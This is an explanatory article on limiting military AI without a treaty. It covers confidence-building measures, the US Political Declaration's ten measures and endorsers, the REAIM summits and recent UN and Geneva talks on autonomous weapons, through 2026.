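# Arms control, confidence-building measures and norms for military AI

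## What does limiting military AI without a treaty involve?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, plan supplies, steer drones, recommend targets and, in some weapons, attack them. No treaty deals specifically with these uses. States have instead tried to limit the dangers through political declarations, summits, national principles, exchanges of information, rules for encounters between forces, talks between rivals and export controls. Military AI means any AI that armed forces use, whether to schedule truck repairs or to steer an armed drone. AI has many definitions, and *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines it in the broadest sense, as techniques that let computers and robots solve problems that previously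 only human thought could solve.

### An encounter in disputed waters

Suppose two states claim the same reef, and each keeps an uncrewed patrol boat there. One boat closes in to film the other. The second boat's software classifies the approach as hostile and jams the radio link that the first boat's operators use to steer it. The operators' screens go blank, and they cannot tell whether the cause is a technical fault or the start of an attack. A crewed warship from the other state is already on its way to hoist their boat out of the water.

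A Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016. Huang, in *China and US 'need rules' for underwater drone clashes*, reported that analysts wanted the two countries to discuss how to handle the next such clash. China's defence ministry said the navy had acted to protect shipping. Iran gave the same reason when it took a US Navy surface drone in 2022, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. It returned the vessel, but Navy specialists found camera equipment missing. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, points out that these manoeuvres would have broken the US-Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the drone had carried a crew.

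Only a political settlement would decide who owns the reef. SIPRI's *Naval incident management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) separates boundary disputes, which need the involvement of the most senior leaders, from other risks at sea, which need separate assessment and remedies. The blank screens are among these other risks, and governments have several tools for dealing with them.

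A ban would restrict the boats themselves. The two governments could agree to leave them unarmed or, as Shugart suggests for the United States and China, never to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. This would be arms control, which means agreed limits among states on the development, possession, deployment or use of weapons. The jamming and the seizure might still happen, but without a missile aboard, the dispute would have less scope to escalate. Each side would also want evidence that the other was keeping its word. Collecting that evidence is called verification. (Engineers also use the word for checking their own systems, a different activity that is usually part of testing, evaluation, validation and verification, or TEVV.) An inspector can look for a launcher on a deck, but it is much harder to establish from outside whether the boat's code allows it to fire without an order.

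A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law. One such norm might be that navies do not jam or blind each other's uncrewed craft. Governments cannot simply decree norms. According to Shugart, norms grow out of a social context, and declarations or agreements can clarify and reinforce them, so he would build new ones on rules that sailors already follow. A state can begin alone by announcing that it will apply its existing rules for encounters at sea to uncrewed vessels too. Breaking Defense reported that experts in a wargame run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution thought this worthwhile for the United States and its allies even if China refused to join, or joined and cheated.

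A political commitment is a written undertaking between states that is not legally binding. Diplomats also call this soft law. A state that breaks such a commitment does not violate a treaty, but it may damage its reputation and lose the trust of its partners.

Notification could help before and during the encounter. Each navy might tell the other in advance where its uncrewed boats will operate and whether they are armed. CNAS (2024) also recommended standard signals for uncrewed craft and a way to indicate that one is out of control. The operators whose screens had gone blank could at least use such a signal to warn the other side that nobody was steering.

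A hotline would let governments ask each other what had happened in an incident, but only if the other side answers. Shugart wrote in 2024 that China had often rebuffed American efforts to restore military links. In his reading, Chinese officials treat an open line as a reward for less hostile behaviour, while Americans want it most when relations are worst. The two governments have since agreed on a channel for serious AI incidents, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described shortly before their leaders met in Shenzhen.

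A government that must approve foreign sales of sensors, engines or navigation software can refuse a buyer, and so delay the day when a third navy or an armed group brings its own boat to the reef. Export licensing doesn't affect the two boats already there if each state built its own. Supplier states often coordinate their licensing decisions in an export control regime, whose members agree, without a treaty, on which goods and technologies they will license.

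### When a boat becomes an autonomous weapon

The same boat can fall under different terms depending on its software. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A boat with a gun is an autonomous weapon if its software is allowed to pick a target and fire. If the software only analyses the radar picture and advises an officer ashore, who then decides, the software is a decision-support system. A boat that only steers itself and takes photographs is neither, though it is still military AI. A software update could move an armed boat from one category to another with no outwardly visible change.

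States disagree about what these terms cover. Bruun and colleagues describe long arguments in Geneva over whether a weapon must "identify" a target, as well as select and engage it, to count as autonomous. India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three functions in the description, partly because they feared that a looser one would cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and most others replied that selection already includes identification, and that the extra word could narrow the talks too far. Most states also wanted to drop the word "lethal" because it would exclude weapons that injure people or damage property, but China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it. Bruun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to states' interests in which weapons a future agreement would leave unrestricted.

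Human control is the ability of a person to understand, authorise and stop a use of force. The most contested question in the field is how much of it states require. In 2025 most governments in the Geneva talks accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and most also accepted that the right amount depends on the circumstances. For example, a gun defending a ship against incoming missiles in open sea plausibly needs less supervision than one firing near a harbour. Governments disagreed about whether the law already requires such control. Austria and Pakistan hold that the law of armed conflict implies it. The United States regards control and judgment as useful guidance for obeying the law but denies that they are existing legal requirements.

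Decision-support systems raise the same problem less visibly, because a person formally makes every decision. An officer with a few seconds to accept or reject a recommendation may have very little control. Governments that wrote to the UN Secretary-General about military AI listed shorter time for targeting decisions among their main concerns.

### Limits on forces and openness about them

Ahead of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the dialogue and its communication channel as confidence-building measures (CBMs). CBMs are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate, in the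 hope of reducing tension and the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan concludes that the proposal is not arms control, because the dialogue and channel would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and neither includes a means of enforcement or verification.

At the reef, arms control would change the boats or what they may do. A confidence-building measure (CBM) would leave both fleets as they were and change what each side knows about the other's. Governments that believe they are in a race can therefore accept CBMs more easily. Lonergan quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Neither government is likely to welcome a cap on its AI, but a telephone line between them would not reduce either side's capabilities.

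A lack of verification is a less reliable sign that a measure is a CBM than a lack of limits. Shugart argues that where trust is low, CBMs too are more likely to succeed if each side can check them, so he would base them on behaviour the other side can observe. His CBMs also go beyond talk. The traditional kinds are exchanges of information, exchanges of observers together with inspections, "rules of the road" for military operations, and restraints on how forces operate. These restraints are close to arms control. If both navies kept their armed uncrewed boats away from the reef during a crisis, they would be limiting deployment, yet Shugart lists such zones as CBMs. Either military could announce one for a few weeks, and neither would have to give up any boats.

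Confidence-building measures (CBMs) help governments that want to avoid a fight, but do little to stop a government that has decided to start one. India and China had several agreements to reduce tension on their border, including limits on military build-ups, and their troops still fought deadly clashes from 2020 onwards. Shugart acknowledges that more soldiers might have died without the agreements. Nobody can test this, or any other claim that a CBM has worked, because that would require knowing what would have happened without the CBM.

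Diplomats classify the talks that work out these measures by who takes part. Track I talks are between officials, Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, and Track II talks involve only private experts. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Washington and Beijing agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026. That dialogue is Track I. (Super Intelligence, or SI, has been the Trump administration's official term for AI since that month. In its documents the term does not mean AI beyond human ability.) Retired admirals and engineers in a Track II meeting could spend two days discussing what "out of control" should mean for a patrol boat without committing anyone, but only officials can open the hotline.

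### The dangers, and the treaty talks

The most obvious danger is an accident in which software that passed its trials meets a situation its developers did not foresee, and operators who trust it too much fail to step in. The other side may then misread the accident as a deliberate order. A state may also misjudge how far it can push its opponent. According to CGSR (2025), a report from a security research centre at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, a state that misjudges which tools its opponent will use against low-level aggression at sea may unexpectedly set off a clash. Escalation is quickest where striking first brings an advantage. Shugart thinks that missile warfare at sea favours the side that attacks effectively first, and that decisions made by AI, or with its help, would leave less time to find out what had happened. Another danger is that the technology will spread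 to other actors, including armed groups that take no part in any hotline. It is uncertain how likely the worst outcome is. Shugart concedes that accidental escalation into open war has been fairly rare, and that states may find it easier to back down after losing a machine than after losing a crew. The drone incident of March 2023 did not lead to fighting between the United States and Russia.

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. The talks take place under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the latest conference extended the talks by two years without a commitment to binding rules. Other approaches developed alongside the talks, partly because a declaration or a bilateral channel needs only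 the states that want it. These approaches can also cover the many military uses of AI that are not weapons, which are outside the scope of the Geneva talks.

### Timeline, 2019 to December 2026

- 2019: Government experts in Geneva agree on guiding principles for autonomous weapons, including that humans remain responsible for decisions on their use.
- 2021: China publishes a position paper on regulating military applications of AI.
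- February 2023: The Hague hosts the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).
- November 2023: The US State Department publishes the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.
- December 2023: The UN General Assembly adopts its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons.
- September 2024: Seoul hosts the second REAIM summit.
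- November 2024: Presidents Biden and Xi agree that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- December 2024: The General Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI in the military domain.
- February 2025: The AI Action Summit in Paris produces a declaration on human control in AI-enabled weapon systems.
- May 2025: Delegates from 96 states attend the first UN-mandated meeting on autonomous weapons in New York.
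- June 2025: UN Secretary-General António Guterres publishes his first report on military AI.
- September 2025: An independent commission that the first REAIM summit set up publishes its report, *Responsible by Design*.
- December 2025: The General Assembly votes 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, for informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026.
- February 2026: A Coruña hosts the third REAIM summit.
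- May 2026: The United States and China agree in Beijing on new AI safety talks, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Washington on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also announces.
- 20 November 2026: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
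- 21 November 2026: The Geneva conference agrees to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028.
- December 2026: Guterres's term ends, and with it the year he had set as the deadline for launching treaty negotiations.

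## What does the Political Declaration ask of the states that endorse it?

The United States released the first version of the Political Declaration on 16 February 2023, the last day of the REAIM summit in The Hague. Some attendees had not expected it, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023). The summit had produced a general call to action, but American officials wanted something more detailed. Their text listed twelve practices for armed forces that use AI. Eight months later, no other government had publicly endorsed it, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey in the American Journal of International Law.

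American diplomats then renegotiated the text with other governments, mostly haggling over single words, according to Depp (2024) in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*. On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. The revised version fits on two pages and replaces the original twelve practices with ten measures.

The Declaration is a political commitment, so it does not add to or change a state's legal obligations. The closest thing to an official commentary is *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023). Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped to develop the Declaration, but Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, did not.

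### The ten measures

The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* applies to "military AI capabilities", a much wider category than weapons. Steene and Jenks count payroll, recruitment, intelligence analysis and decision-support systems among these capabilities. The declaration's measures are lettered A to J.

States should ensure that their armed forces adopt the Declaration's principles (A). They should also take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to keep their use of AI within international law (B). In a legal review, lawyers examine whether forces could lawfully use a new system. Steene and Jenks mention training and channels for reporting violations as other possible steps. Under measure B, states should also consider how AI could help them protect civilians better.

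Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications" (C). Steene and Jenks point out that this measure does not cover use in operations. As an example of good practice, they cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

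Several measures deal with the people who build and operate the systems. These people should exercise "appropriate care" (E). Those who use a system, or approve its use, need enough training to understand its limits and to resist automation bias (G), the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking. Design methods, data sources and documentation should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" (F). The word "their" is important because, as Steene and Jenks explain, the measure gives nobody outside a state's own defence establishment a right to inspect this material.

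States should take "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias" (D). The word "unintended" is there because a defence ministry might want some bias. For example, software that screens officers for promotion could deliberately favour those who speak a scarce language.

The remaining measures concern engineering. A system should have "explicit, well-defined uses" (H), and its developers should test it rigorously within those uses for as long as it is in service (I). If it keeps learning after deployment, someone should monitor whether its safety features still work. H supports I, since a team cannot properly test a system without a defined purpose. This is easier to get wrong than it sounds. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), Mallory Stewart, then the State Department's assistant secretary for arms control,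 mentioned lawyers who had used ChatGPT to write briefs and cited invented cases.

Finally, states should have "appropriate safeguards" against failures (J), such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to respond when a system does not behave as intended, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems".

Six of the Declaration's ten measures use "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each state decides what the word means. Steene and Jenks defend this flexibility for testing and safeguards. They think both should be stricter when a failure would have worse consequences, so a missile would need more testing than a payroll program.

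The Declaration follows its list of measures with six undertakings. Endorsing states will implement the measures, make their commitment public and "release appropriate information" about implementation. They will also support other efforts towards responsible use, keep talking to each other, refine the measures or add new ones, and promote the measures to the rest of the world.

### What the negotiators changed

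Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced all twelve practices of the February version, so a direct comparison is possible.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans control all actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" only |
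| National principles | "Adopt, publish, and implement" | "Adopt and implement" |
| Exports of military AI | A subject for talks among endorsers | No mention |
| Deactivation | A capability that states should build into their systems | One example of a safeguard |
| Audit | Methods and data are auditable | Also transparent, but only to a state's own defence personnel |
| Automation bias | No mention | A subject for training |
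| Protection of civilians | Only through compliance with the law | States also consider how AI could improve it |

The most important clause dropped from the declaration called for "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Depp explains that many governments without nuclear arms feared that agreeing to constrain such weapons would seem to legitimise them. Dropping the clause made little difference to American policy, which had included almost the same promise since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Depp still regretted the omission, because the clause would have covered one of the most consequential uses of AI, and suggested that the United States pursue the commitment with the other permanent members of the Security Council.

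In resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly took note of a November 2024 statement by China and the United States on keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also took note of a similar affirmation by France and the United Kingdom, and urged other states to follow. The US-Chinese wording is narrower than the clause dropped from the Political Declaration because it does not mention the actions that inform the decision, such as the analysis of early-warning data.

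The negotiators kept the pledge to continue discussions, which Depp thought they had also abandoned, but moved it to the undertakings. They dropped the suggestion that those discussions cover exports, so the Declaration now contains nothing on what a state should require of a foreign buyer.

### A drone with a jammed radio link

If an enemy jams the radio link between a strike drone and its pilot, and the drone selects and attacks a vehicle instead of returning home, it becomes an autonomous weapon at that point. Has the state that launched it broken its commitments under the Political Declaration?

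A state does not go against the Declaration merely by letting a drone choose its target. None of the ten measures requires a person to select or approve a target, and the Declaration describes autonomy neutrally, as operation "without further human intervention after activation". Whether the state has followed the measures depends on what it did beforehand. It has followed five of them if lawyers reviewed the mode the drone uses when its link is jammed (measure B), a senior official oversaw it (C), the commander knew what the drone would do in that mode (G), engineers designed the mode for a defined purpose (H), and they tested it under realistic jamming (I). A state whose troops loaded untested targeting software the night before has failed at least H and I. If the target turned out to be an ambulance, the attack might violate the law of armed conflict, but that law applies to all states,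 including those that have not endorsed the Declaration.

Measure J is the difficult one to meet because the jamming that cuts off the pilot would also block an order to stop. The government can argue that the measure concerns unintended behaviour and that the drone behaved as intended. It can also build the safeguard into the drone. Steene and Jenks give the example of space rockets that monitor themselves and self-destruct faster than a human controller could react. A drone that shuts down after ten minutes, or when it leaves a fixed area, would have a comparable safeguard.

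The February text would have made this defence somewhat harder, because it required the ability to disengage or deactivate a system and mentioned human judgment. The government could still have replied that the commander exercised that judgment at launch. Other states could not easily check any of these claims, because the Declaration gives them no access to the design records.

### Who has endorsed it

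When implementation began on 13 November 2023, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45 endorsing states besides the United States. Breaking Defense reported 54 endorsers, including the United States, by March 2024. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in SIPRI's 2025 yearbook, put the number at 58 at the end of 2024. More than half of the early endorsers were European, but Depp also noted Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic, and concluded that the United States had gained support well beyond its treaty allies.

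China has not endorsed the Declaration, as the South China Morning Post reported at the time, though some later accounts list it as an endorser. They may have confused the Declaration with the summit's call to action, which China did support. Russia, which the organisers had not invited to The Hague, has not endorsed the Declaration either. According to Depp, writing in March 2024, neither had India, Pakistan, Israel, Norway, which is a NATO ally, or the Philippines, where Washington may want to base autonomous systems.

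These absences limit what the Declaration can do about the dangers of a clash between rivals. It creates no shared expectations between the United States and China, or between India and Pakistan. Depp argues that talking only to governments that already agree "does little to change behavior", and that a norm begins to constrain states when it gains members that would not otherwise follow it.

### Working groups, and silence since 2024

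The endorsers held their first plenary meeting near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that 161 participants from 60 countries attended. Fourteen of those countries had not endorsed the text and attended as observers.

The meeting set up three working groups for a year. The United States and Bahrain led the one on assurance, which covered well-defined uses, testing and safeguards, including a switch that lets humans turn a system off. Canada and Portugal led the one on accountability, which covered training, documentation and care by personnel. Austria led the one on oversight, which covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and reducing bias. Austria is also among the leading sponsors of UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, so it evidently did not see the Declaration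 as a substitute for them.

Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon, whose staff demonstrated an online toolkit for putting AI principles into practice. Stewart told Breaking Defense that the process was valuable because governments could talk to each other about military uses specifically, without the activists and companies that attend REAIM. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* records an October 2024 side event where the endorsers presented their expert exchanges and capacity-building.

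They had planned a second plenary for 2025. There appears to be no public record that it took place or that the working groups produced a final report. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026), Horowitz and Kahn referred to the capacity-building "previously done" under the Declaration and described the United States as stepping back from leadership.

Other Trump administration decisions suggest the same. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration complained that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome" regulation (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, 2026). In December 2025 the United States was one of a handful of states to vote against the UN resolutions on military AI and on autonomous weapons. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relayed a Washington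 Post report that American and Russian negotiators had removed provisions on ethics and oversight from a draft UN agreement on AI weapons.

None of this amounts to a withdrawal from the Declaration. The text has no expiry date and no procedure for leaving, so a government that loses interest can stop holding meetings. In November 2026 the US administration still preferred voluntary guidelines, the form the Declaration takes, to binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026). Much of the Declaration also derives from the Pentagon's AI principles, which date from Trump's first term.

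### The case against it, and the reply

Critics object, largely correctly, that the Declaration codifies what the United States was already doing. American officials hardly deny it. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* quotes Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's policy chief, as saying that the text "builds on" more than a decade of the department's work. The measure on bias closely follows a 2020 Pentagon principle and is even closer to a NATO one. Endorsing the Declaration therefore required Washington to change very little.

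The lack of a reporting duty is, if anything, a more serious weakness. Under the Declaration, states should "release appropriate information", but there is no deadline, no set format and no body to receive or compare the reports. A government could publish a paragraph on its website and claim to have complied. A rival would learn almost nothing from this, so the Declaration does little as a confidence-building measure.

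Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons object to the whole approach. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, called the February version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine such a treaty. The objection reflects a disagreement about the law. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* observes that a non-binding text implies that existing international law already regulates military AI adequately, a premise the campaigners reject. The final version says it is without prejudice to discussions elsewhere, but Bruun and colleagues note that the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report still recorded a concern that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the field.

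Defenders reply that other states needed the text more than the United States did. Many armed forces are adopting AI with haphazard policies or none, as Horowitz and Kahn point out, and a defence ministry without specialists can use the ten measures as a checklist. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official in 2024, said that the aim was to build states' ability to meet the standards, and that the Declaration should not be "just a piece of paper". This defence is reasonable, but there is little public evidence for it. Pentagon staff reported enthusiastic feedback from allied delegations, but that does not show that any of their ministries adopted a new policy or improved a test programme.

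The defence also relies on the training and exchanges that seem to have lapsed. A ministry can quickly copy measure I into its regulations, but it still has to learn how to test a system that keeps changing. Horowitz and Kahn propose that middle powers bring this work into the REAIM process, which those states have led from the start, and continue it whether or not Washington and Beijing take part.

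## What have the REAIM summits and the UN talks on military AI produced?

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits so that governments could discuss military AI with companies, academics and campaigners. Each of the three summits produced a document for states to endorse that is not legally binding. The documents have become more detailed, but fewer states have endorsed the latest than either of the earlier two. Since starting the summits, the two governments have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. Large majorities there have backed resolutions that ask states to do little more than share their views.

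### Three documents and their supporters

The Call to Action, issued in The Hague in February 2023, was the most general of the three REAIM documents. Its supporters wanted political leaders to pay attention to military AI and invited states to draw up national policies. The Seoul Blueprint for Action of September 2024 contained more principles, including human responsibility for the use of AI, and began to consider how states might govern the technology in future. The *Pathways to Action* of February 2026 is mostly about how to put these principles into practice.

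| | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
| Endorsing states | More than 50 | More than 60 | 35 on the day, 45 later |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |

The figures for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Sources conflict on whether China supported the 2023 text. RSIS reports that China supported it but not the Seoul text, while a Reuters story published in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), leaves China out of the supporters of both. RSIS is more likely to be right, because the Reuters story seems to treat the two texts as one. It calls what states endorsed at both summits a "blueprint for action", which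 is the title of the Seoul text only.

Some governments endorsed the A Coruña text only after the summit. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 signed on the day. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. Headlines reporting that about a third of participants had signed therefore overstated the decline, though 45 is well below the Seoul figure.

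About two-thirds of the 45 endorsing states are European. The others include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, Ghana and Chile. Norway, Pakistan and the Philippines also endorsed the text, though they had not endorsed the American Political Declaration by March 2024. Three of the nine nuclear-armed states (France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom) endorsed the text. Russia, India and Israel have endorsed neither the text nor the declaration.

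### What the A Coruña text recommends

The recommendations, which begin at paragraph 8, are in some places firmer than the Political Declaration. Paragraph 16 recommends legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, whereas the Declaration calls for "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews". Under paragraph 12, decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". According to the recommendations, the right degree of human involvement also depends partly on the operators' training and how tired they are, which is sensible because an exhausted officer can easily approve whatever the software recommends.

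Several paragraphs recommend practices for defence ministries. The people who will operate a system should take part in developing and testing it, and should have time to become familiar with it before they use it in operations (paragraph 13). Ministries should write TEVV requirements into procurement rules and limit each system to the uses for which engineers have tested it (15). They should also keep audit trails and have a way of reporting incidents (18). Paragraph 21 encourages each state to appoint a national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". This is one of the few recommendations whose adoption an outsider could easily check.

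Paragraph 11, which is more unusual for a diplomatic text, warns that advances in AI may outpace the methods for assuring that systems are safe, and it mentions artificial general intelligence "or even Artificial Superintelligence" among those advances. The first term usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and the second usually means AI that far exceeds them. None of the Political Declaration's ten measures addresses AI that advanced.

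Paragraph 23 covers confidence-building measures, which states should undertake "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate". It has four parts:

- sharing information on national policies, oversight and methods of legal review and risk assessment, where national security allows;
- encouraging seminars, table-top exercises and exchanges of lessons learned;
- exploring opportunities for visits to facilities or centres of excellence;
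- considering arrangements for communication in a crisis.

The wording is weaker for the more demanding measures. States would share a policy document, which many of them publish anyway, but would only "consider" a crisis line. The measures would also do the most good between adversaries, but adversaries have rarely both endorsed the text. Pakistan endorsed it without India, Ukraine without Russia, Armenia without Azerbaijan, and South Korea without North Korea. The clearest exception is Greece and Turkey, whose forces have a long history of tense encounters in the Aegean. If they set up an exchange about uncrewed aircraft or vessels under paragraph 23, that would be better evidence of the text's usefulness than another dozen endorsements.

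The A Coruña document formally commits states to less than the Political Declaration does. The Declaration's endorsers undertook to implement its measures and to release some information about how they were doing so. Those who endorsed the A Coruña document "invite all stakeholders", themselves included, to follow its recommendations and do not promise any reports, so a government could endorse it and do nothing without breaking an undertaking.

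The summit process has also produced work that does not depend on signatures. At A Coruña, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies that build military AI. Staff from Microsoft and Hitachi America were among the collaborators (UNIDIR, 2026). The guidelines are still at an early stage, and UNIDIR is looking for more companies to help develop them. UNIDIR also ran regional consultations in 2025, and Kenya hosted the African round for the second year running. Governments that will mostly buy military AI from abroad may get more from them than from the summit texts, because the consultations covered procurement and what to do after an incident.

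### The Global Commission's advice

The summit in The Hague also led to an independent Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. According to HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, Dutch prime minister Dick Schoof announced the commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, at the UN Security Council in September 2025. One of the commissioners, Michael Horowitz, later proposed with Kahn that the Political Declaration's training work move into REAIM, a process in which he had taken part.

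The commission started from three principles: international law applies; the design, development and testing of military AI should be systematic throughout a system's life; and the people involved should be able to exercise informed judgment. RSIS lists five core recommendations that follow from them, and compares each with the A Coruña text:

| Recommendation | In Pathways to Action? |
|---|---|
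| Base military AI on ethical principles and international law | Yes |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life | Yes |
| Conclude a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use | No |
| Set up a permanent dialogue mechanism | No |
| Create a central network of experts to spread knowledge | No |

States accepted the two recommendations that each could carry out alone. The other three would need a treaty or a standing institution. The endorsing states did "take note" of the whole report, a diplomatic phrase that does not imply agreement.

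RSIS is slightly too strict about the expert network. Paragraph 24 of the A Coruña text encourages regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contact points, which could serve some of the same functions without a central office. The text clearly lacks the other two items, a dialogue mechanism and a nuclear agreement. RSIS attributes the first gap to the cost of running new bodies and the second to the reluctance of nuclear-armed states to accept conditions on their arsenals.

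A General Assembly vote supports the nuclear part of this explanation. In resolution 80/23, from late 2025, the Assembly demanded that states keep human control over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained. The Assembly took note of China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States' own statements on nuclear decisions. These four states may have objected to the resolution's wider wording, which covers whole command systems as well as the final decision, or to taking instructions on the subject from states without nuclear weapons. Whatever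 their reasons, a binding agreement of the kind the commission wanted looks unlikely.

### The same sponsors at the United Nations

The Dutch and South Korean governments took a first resolution on military AI, 79/239, to the General Assembly in 2024. Such resolutions pass by majority vote, so no single state can block them, but they are not binding. This one led the Secretary-General to ask governments, companies and researchers for their views on military AI, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", as UNIDIR quotes the request. The sponsors thus avoided overlap with the separate Geneva talks on those weapons.

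The answers went into a report with the document number A/80/78, the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). It summarises what states submitted "without prejudice to their individual positions", and so records opinions without settling any disagreement between them. South Korea also paid for a series of discussions that year, which UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025* summarises. (UNODA is the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.)

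A second resolution, 80/58, went to the First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament before the full Assembly votes. In a United Nations transcript of the session, the Dutch delegate thanks 63 co-sponsors. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by a large majority, with the United States and Russia opposed. The full Assembly adopted it in December by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Burundi and North Korea among the five opposed.

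The resolution these governments opposed was modest. According to UNODA, it provided for a three-day meeting in 2026, open to the Red Cross, academics, campaigners and industry, and a factual summary for the First Committee. Including such groups overlaps with REAIM's main selling point, because the states endorsing the A Coruña text say their presence is what sets the summits apart.

The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), shows that the discussion was still at an early stage. The second session had an hour for terminology, and its first guiding question was "What is the 'military domain'?" Three sessions then covered the life cycle of an AI system, from design to withdrawal from service. Another covered AI's connections with cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks,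 including how civilian models might affect cybersecurity. Proposals for new norms got one hour on the last day. Bruun and colleagues had found that many of the 2025 discussions on AI and security were still about terms and concerns, and the June agenda was similar.

The United States did not attend the UN meeting, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Its absence was a particular loss because experts there discussed Maven Smart System, the software that American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran between February and April. Participants worried that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgment, leading to escalation and civilian deaths. American officials could have explained how their officers reviewed the software's suggestions, or whether they had time to.

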